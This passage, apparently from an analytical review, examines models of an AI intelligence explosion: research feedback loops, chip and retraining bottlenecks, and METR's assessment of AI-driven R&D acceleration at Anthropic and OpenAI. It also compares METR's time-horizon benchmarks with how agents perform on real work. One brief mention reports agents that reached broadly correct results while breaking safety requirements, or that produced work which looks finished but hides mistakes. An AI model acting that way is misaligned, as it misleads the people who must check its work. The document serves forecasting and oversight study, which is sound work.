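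With the new model's median settings, better research taste alone does not produce an explosion. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes about 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each took about 30% less time. Doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's runs. Takeoff can still be quick in the other runs because the model also assumes a growing supply of chips. With Eli Lifland's settings, 26% of runs went from fully automated programming to superintelligence within a year, and 43% did so within three. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model ignores AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

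### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Forethought's main model and the tenfold calculation both begin after AI has taken over all the research. Davidson's 2023 model also tried to cover the period before that. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and let AI take over more of them as effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) increased. The extra research improved software and hardware, which let AI take over more tasks. This captures the gradual build-up that Christiano expected, but using the model requires guessing how much effective compute separates 20% automation from 100%.

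Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it do research. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if

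(direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the yearly flow of improvements by 0.4% and also raises capability by 0.5%. If each 1% of capability adds 0.8% to research, the total increase is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%, and the acceleration fades. If each 1% of capability adds 1.4%, the total is 1.1%, and progress speeds up by itself. Having AI do all the research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this to happen.

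Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop can sustain an acceleration if each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents arrived is 9%, so the loop seems too weak so far, although they think it has been getting stronger. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of how much faster they work, a kind of evidence with well-known problems. Even if the figure passed 15%, the acceleration could be short-lived, because the effects in the formula can weaken later.

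### Not enough chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, and how much this slows research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to chips, σ is the percentage by which a developer trying to save money would raise its ratio of labour to chips. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing.

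A standard formula for research output, with labour *L* and chips *C* equally important at the start, is

output = [½*L*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*C*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose automation multiplies labour by 900, as in Forethought's scenario, while the number of chips stays the same:

| σ | Research output with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
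| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, adding any number of AI researchers could at most double the pace, and the loop would stall almost immediately, regardless of r's past value. Forethought assumes σ is 1, the lowest value without this cap.

Nobody has established the value of σ. According to Tadepalli, a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found values ranging from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on how large experiments have to be. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Better algorithms alone do not solve this problem, because they reduce the compute an experiment needs but also let the developer train a more advanced model, which then requires larger experiments.

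The usual reply is that researchers already learn a lot from small experiments. They train a series of small models, see how performance improves with size, and extrapolate. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the chips would slow them down by only 40%. Lifland adds that a company with plenty of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer chips. These are good reasons to doubt a σ near zero. But a workforce 900 times as large would leave each researcher with a nine-hundredth of the chips, far less than the tenth the interviewees were asked about. Of the things that could slow takeoff, a shortage of chips is the most likely to prevent an explosion altogether.

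### Time to train the next model

At r = 1.5, the tenth doubling in the basic loop takes 11 days, but a large training run can last three months or more. If each gain required training a new model, the doublings could not happen that quickly.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease. He shows that, however much each generation improves on the last, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the loop turns infinitely many times before then. The generation time therefore has to shrink quickly towards zero. The earlier equations do not capture this requirement because they treat improvement as continuous.

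Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that automation will shorten the loop to some minimum, after which growth will continue at a fast but steady rate and later level off. Takeoff could still be very fast. If each trip round the loop doubles AI's ability and the time per trip falls from a year to a month, growth goes from doubling every year to a 4,096-fold increase every year. The time needed for retraining is a strong argument against a takeoff lasting days, but only a weak one against a takeoff lasting a year.

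Developers can also avoid part of the delay by improving a finished model with further training or better tools, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten the next run. But using efficiency gains to shorten a run leaves less for making the model stronger. For example, a developer could put all of a 16-fold gain in training efficiency into a stronger model that still takes three months to train, or cut the run to about three weeks and have only a fourfold gain left for making the model stronger. Forethought tested a version in which some software progress goes into faster training and found that its broad conclusions held.

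### Tasks that AI cannot do

If people still have to do some part of the research, that part eventually sets the pace. Tadepalli models research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to the result. With human labour *L* and a share α of tasks that AI can do, the most research anyone can produce, even with unlimited AI labour, is

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, automating half of them at most doubles research output, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten at most. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370 times.

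An explosion can therefore happen while people still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough. To estimate that speed, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work still left to people, which is more than three times as fast as an explosion requires.

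AI also has to become more efficient to run, or a fixed number of chips will supply less and less labour to each task as more tasks are automated. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 barely meets this condition. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Learning exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

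His conclusion about automation depends heavily on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A senior researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which of two experiments deserves a month of computing time, but AI might master that decision long after it can handle week-long programming jobs. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect what may be the most serious constraint.

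### How much better software can get

Software cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. Forethought guesses that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. It bases this range on an estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, then adds possible gains from better data and better learning methods. It says this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

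A limit can slow progress long before software reaches it. In Forethought's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is six factors of ten away, or about 20 doublings, acceleration ends after the fourth doubling. If it is 16 factors of ten away, acceleration ends after the ninth. Progress then continues at a high but falling speed. The decline in r might come later and more suddenly than the model assumes, and Forethought says its version could be too aggressive or too conservative. The gradual decline is one reason the model's results lie between a fizzle and the endless acceleration in the first two rows of the basic loop.

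Ord adds that an explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, for instance because neural networks can do no better or because the training data lack what a system would need to learn. He also notes that most of these equations describe cheaper AI labour more directly than smarter AI. The two are only loosely linked. Forethought quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many AI researchers, who each think four times as fast and are significantly more capable.

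Such gains could also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. In AI research, programming and mathematics, a system can try something, check the result automatically and learn from it within minutes or hours. Chan and colleagues expect fields like biology to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. For example, an experiment may still take weeks because cells need time to grow, even if AI has become far better at designing its successor.

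## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forethought and the AI Futures Project had to guess how much AI would speed up research because AI companies had released little data about it. In the second half of 2026, METR got a closer look at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

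METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

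### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which redraws METR's chart on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

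A confidence interval of this kind allows for scatter in the scores but takes the rest of the analysis for granted. Other reasonable choices change the answer a good deal:

| Reading of the scores | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's estimate in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| One jump at Claude Mythos Preview, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 times after the jump |
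| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR offered two explanations for the 1.4: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than the confidence interval.

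The unreleased models matter a lot here. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these models are why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept their old pace.

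A jump brings some progress forward once, whereas a steeper line adds more every year. Anthropic's figures from the spring look more like a jump. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only about 1 point above it. The newer internal models are evidence against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper line fits the data quite well. dprkay also suspects that two of the extra data points are versions of models already on the chart. If so, the extra points provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate models would.

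### Compute, reasoning and catching up

More computing power could explain faster progress only if it had also started growing faster. Suppose a company had tripled its training compute every year. Tripling it again would keep its models improving at about the old pace. To double that pace through compute alone, the company would have to multiply its compute by about nine every year.

METR had figures for training compute in many areas and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. This counts against one of the explanations for the Mythos jump in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where Benjamin Todd suggested that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Todd based this on Mythos costing about five times as much to use, whereas METR could look at the company's figures.

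Even if training compute is ruled out, the acceleration could have other causes, such as more staff, better data or more chips for experiments. METR listed non-AI factors among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Another reason was that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Todd had similarly suggested that Anthropic may have been behind on the index and then caught up.

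A change in training methods can also double the pace of progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, a form of reinforcement learning.

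The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may have got the same boost as OpenAI, a year later. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that the best scores on Epoch AI's index started rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. People attribute OpenAI's speedup to reasoning and Anthropic's to coding agents. Nobody credited agents with the 2024 speedup, because they weren't good enough then.

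METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in the central estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

One argument for AI's growing role is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more research effort. But according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new rate after 2024, which suggests that a change in training can also have a lasting effect. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether AI's growing role or a change in training explains most of Anthropic's acceleration.

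### A smaller change at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures, published two weeks later, show much less acceleration. Its rate of 16.4 points a year, on its own version of the index, is only about 17% above Epoch AI's 14. Some of that gap could come from differences between the two indexes or the models they include.

The comparison fits nostalgebraist's explanation fairly well. Reasoning models had already sped up OpenAI's progress by late 2024, so 14 points a year is a high baseline. If coding agents could easily double a laboratory's pace, one might expect OpenAI's pace to have doubled again.

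But OpenAI's heavy use of agents is recent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The 16.4-point rate covers a period that began in August 2025, mostly before this heavy use. If agents began speeding up development in the summer, the rate would barely reflect it, especially since better research takes time to reach a finished model.

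Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI still describe AI mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". OpenAI's staff credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea came from a person but began working well only after Codex suggested a change.

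### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

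Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a real concern for anyone worried about a fast takeoff, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

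The study had other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR did, however, criticise Anthropic's public risk report from August, saying that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more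 likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, thinks it already has.

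In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If reasonable analyses of the same scores range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, those scores alone can't show whether a company has reached a threshold of two.

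### Uplift to a person and acceleration of the whole

A company can make its researchers several times as productive and still speed up its progress only a little. Cotra explains that this is because the extra labour first has to produce better software, and the software then has to improve the models.

Suppose half of normal progress comes from more training compute and half from better software, the split Forethought uses. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, it supplies half a year's worth of progress each year. To make two years of progress in one, software has to supply the remaining year and a half, three times its usual contribution.

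If labour and chips for experiments matter equally in software research, and σ (how easily one can replace the other) is 1, research output rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it with the same chips then takes nine times the labour. With these assumptions, the relation between uplift and acceleration looks like this:

| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
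| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a labour uplift of about four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times for October 2026, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. By a tenfold uplift, she means that everyone at Anthropic would work as if they had ten days for each day that passed outside, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

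The calculation also bears on whether a shortage of chips for experiments could stop an intelligence explosion. If σ is 0.5, software research can at most double in speed, so overall progress could rise only to 1.5 times its usual pace. METR's central estimate, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, implies 1.7 times. Taken at face value, that suggests AI labour can replace experiments more easily than more pessimistic models assume, or that AI also helps researchers get more out of each chip. A σ of 0.5 remains possible at the bottom of METR's range, where the total acceleration is 1.3 times.

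### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff do report an uplift of about the size that Cotra calculated. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR called the poll answers very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Respondents may also have meant different things by a gain. If someone spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding and now does that part ten times as fast, the week's work takes 25.6 hours. That person could truthfully report a tenfold gain in coding, but the gain for the whole job is only about 1.6 times.

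People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

That result concerned older tools, and METR tried again with newer ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an uncertain speed-up in the newer data. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took about 4% less time, and that range also included no effect. Some programmers were unwilling to take part without AI or held back the tasks on which they most wanted it, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. METR's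 trials therefore show that people are poor judges of how much faster they work, but not that Anthropic's staff are wrong about the much stronger models they had in October 2026.

Surveys have other problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

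Counts of code don't rely on memory, but they measure quantity rather than value. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was writing for himself, calculated that the eightfold increase still implies a researcher uplift of more than twofold, as long as each line is as good and as concise as before (Kwa, 2026). However, if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the increase in useful code is less than threefold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

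It is better to ask people what they would give up to keep the tools. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim of fourfold productivity this way. On that reading, Anthropic should be as happy with its AI tools as it would be with no AI and technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls an uplift that large very unlikely.

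The iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If 60% of the team with agents does as much work as the whole team without them, the agents multiply labour by about 1.7. On the assumptions in the table above, this would make overall progress about 15% faster, close to the 17% increase in OpenAI's index. Some of that agreement is surely luck, but a multiplier of 1.7 is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's measured progress than a twelvefold uplift would be.

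Another OpenAI poll points to a larger uplift. Of 28 researchers, 27 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Many people would say an extra engineer nearly doubles what one researcher can do, though briefing and supervising a colleague also takes time. The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, even within one company.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

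METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of these limits had changed several times as it got more information.

The next year's models should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic has caught up with a better way of training, its scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year, or more slowly as the method yields smaller gains. If AI is driving the acceleration and nothing else slows progress, the rate should rise again. If the pace doubled steadily over the year, scores would rise by about 42 points instead of 29. Anthropic will need harder tests to detect that difference, because its models already score near the maximum on a growing number of the current ones.

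## How much of the measured capability works without supervision?

Capability scores and time horizons come mostly from tests in which an agent works alone on a well-defined task. In 2025, when the best system could do hour-long tasks about half the time, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI had not automated more of the work that takes people less than an hour. People were still writing emails, for example, though most take less than an hour to write. How much AI can do without supervision depends on how often it succeeds, how closely real work resembles the tests, and whether the gap between tests and real work is closing.

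### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues built METR's original set of 170 tasks from three collections. The first had 66 tiny programming steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. The second had 97 software tasks that took between a minute and 30 hours, and the third had seven machine-learning research problems, each counted as eight hours.

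METR measured the length of a task by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. An agent tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task was scored on a continuous scale, METR set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

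For each model, METR then fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. If β is 0.5, those figures are 67% and 33%, so task length is a weaker predictor of success.

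The human times are a weak point. On the two harder collections, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR's times include only successful attempts, so some hard tasks may take people longer than recorded. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small, biased sample of its own peers. Kwa and colleagues partly address this worry by noting that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. They therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon, and the trend is helpful for judging speed.

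### What reliability costs

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work that nobody checks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. We can estimate what a higher bar would cost by assuming that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success is then (½)^(*t*/*h*), and the longest task it can do with probability *p* is

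*h* × log(1/*p*) / log 2

An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is only 0.0145 times its 50% horizon, so an agent that can complete an eight-hour task half the time can complete a task of only about seven minutes 99% of the time.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show a steeper cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The second column below assumes a constant risk of failure, and the third uses the logistic curve that passes through METR's two figures:

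| Success rate | Horizon with constant risk | Horizon on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure is not a reliable estimate. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons with confidence at very high success rates, and the curve may change shape at those rates. The 80% horizon, which falls within the range METR tested, is 0.09 times the 50% horizon instead of 0.32 times.

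If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate would have fallen from 80% on 27-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of about 84 minutes. It still succeeded half the time on tasks more than three times that long. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model, so it can do some long ones reliably and almost never manages some short ones. METR saw this pattern when it tested GPT-5 on two-hour tasks.

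If an agent fails through random slips, a user who wants to stop supervising it can run it several times and compare the results. Rerunning won't help when the agent cannot do a certain kind of task at all, so someone has to know which tasks to keep away from it.

The 80% horizon has also fallen relative to the 50% horizon. Based on the figures in *tdko's shortform* (tdko, 2025), it was 0.22 times the 50% horizon for OpenAI's o3 and 0.18 times for GPT-5, so the ratio roughly halved with Opus 4.5. Part of this may be measurement error. METR thought the upper limit of its range for Opus 4.5, over 20 hours, was probably noise from limited test data. A comment on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that some METR staff suspected noise had raised the 50% figures of several recent models. If they were right, these models were more consistent than the ratio suggests, but less capable on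 long tasks than their 50% figures suggest.

### What the tests leave out

METR has acknowledged that its tasks differ from ordinary work. As Witkin recounts, a program can score all of them, none involves interacting with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues measured some of these differences by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves of the set. This is some evidence that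 models become capable of messier work later but improve at it at a similar rate, though the tasks covered only the tidier half of the scale. The trend on messier work, such as the evaluations that METR asked models to design in November 2026, is hard to measure because people have to judge each result.

ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests agents on everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, which scoring by result alone would have missed.

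### Agents at work in OpenAI and Google

Companies can study real work because their staff now give agents thousands of jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI described an AI classifier that reviewed its researchers' sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months of the data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

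An agent that succeeds with help may save a researcher most of a day, but that success does not show that it can act alone. The November figures of 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks are better evidence of this because the agents had no help.

These averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluation, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI reports a 35% success rate for launching training runs, though agents were good at monitoring runs already under way. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research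 infrastructure.

TechRadar adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Someone who can't tell the good 46% from the rest has to check all the work. Checking may still be much quicker than doing the work, but it limits how many agents one person can use well.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and some failures come from faulty tools. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not much change his conclusions.

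He compares these lengths with estimates from Epoch AI's capabilities index. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon roughly every four months, and the 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index would double it roughly every two. The resulting estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times Naam's figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

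### Whose minutes?

Part of that gap arises because METR timed people who knew the field but had never seen the project, and they work more slowly than the people who maintain it. On problems in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times.

A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's test-takers between 80 minutes and almost five hours. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold, and Google's 41-fold gap to between twofold and eightfold. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold, and a full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

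This correction works only if the companies' estimates are for someone who knows the code. OpenAI's September report describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimated the time for a competent outsider, the correction doesn't apply, and most of Naam's gap remains. The maintainer comparison also used only a few problems from one organisation's code, so the true factor at OpenAI could be outside the range of 5 to 18.

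Even if the whole 33-fold gap is real, it may matter little for the speed of takeoff. If horizons on real work double every four months, as those on tests roughly do, real work lags tests by five doublings, or about 20 months. That noticeably delays when AI can do a given job alone, but it does not change how quickly AI then moves from hour-long jobs to month-long ones.

### Is the gap constant or widening?

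Naam understands this arithmetic but denies that real work follows the same trend. He writes that the length of tasks agents could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This part of his critique matters most for takeoff speed.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Suppose that two-to-four-hour tasks take about 2.8 hours on average and four-to-eight-hour tasks about 5.7, and draw METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month:

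| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon doubled nearly as fast as horizons on tests have recently. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which is consistent with Naam's claim. Agents got much better at longer tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. METR's tests showed the same split in 2025, which makes it less likely that either result is due purely to chance.

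Getting from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours, at 80% success, requires a little over nine doublings. If the difference in doubling times lasts, that would take nearly four years at five months per doubling and more than fourteen years at 19 months.

But the 80% row is extrapolated from tasks much longer than 16 minutes, and small changes in the data can shift it a lot. If agents had finished 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes and a doubling time of under five months. This is because a lower success rate on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which implies better results on short ones. Naam's conclusion draws on more of OpenAI's monthly data than these four percentages, but his comparison covers only four months.

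People have read too much into a short flat stretch before. In August 2025, tdko took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the steepest line in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of that year. A few months later, Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes seemed to confirm this. Then Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, according to METR's chart as Naam presents it, so the steep forecast was only a few months early on the tests. The figures for real work could jump in the same way, but they hadn't by October.

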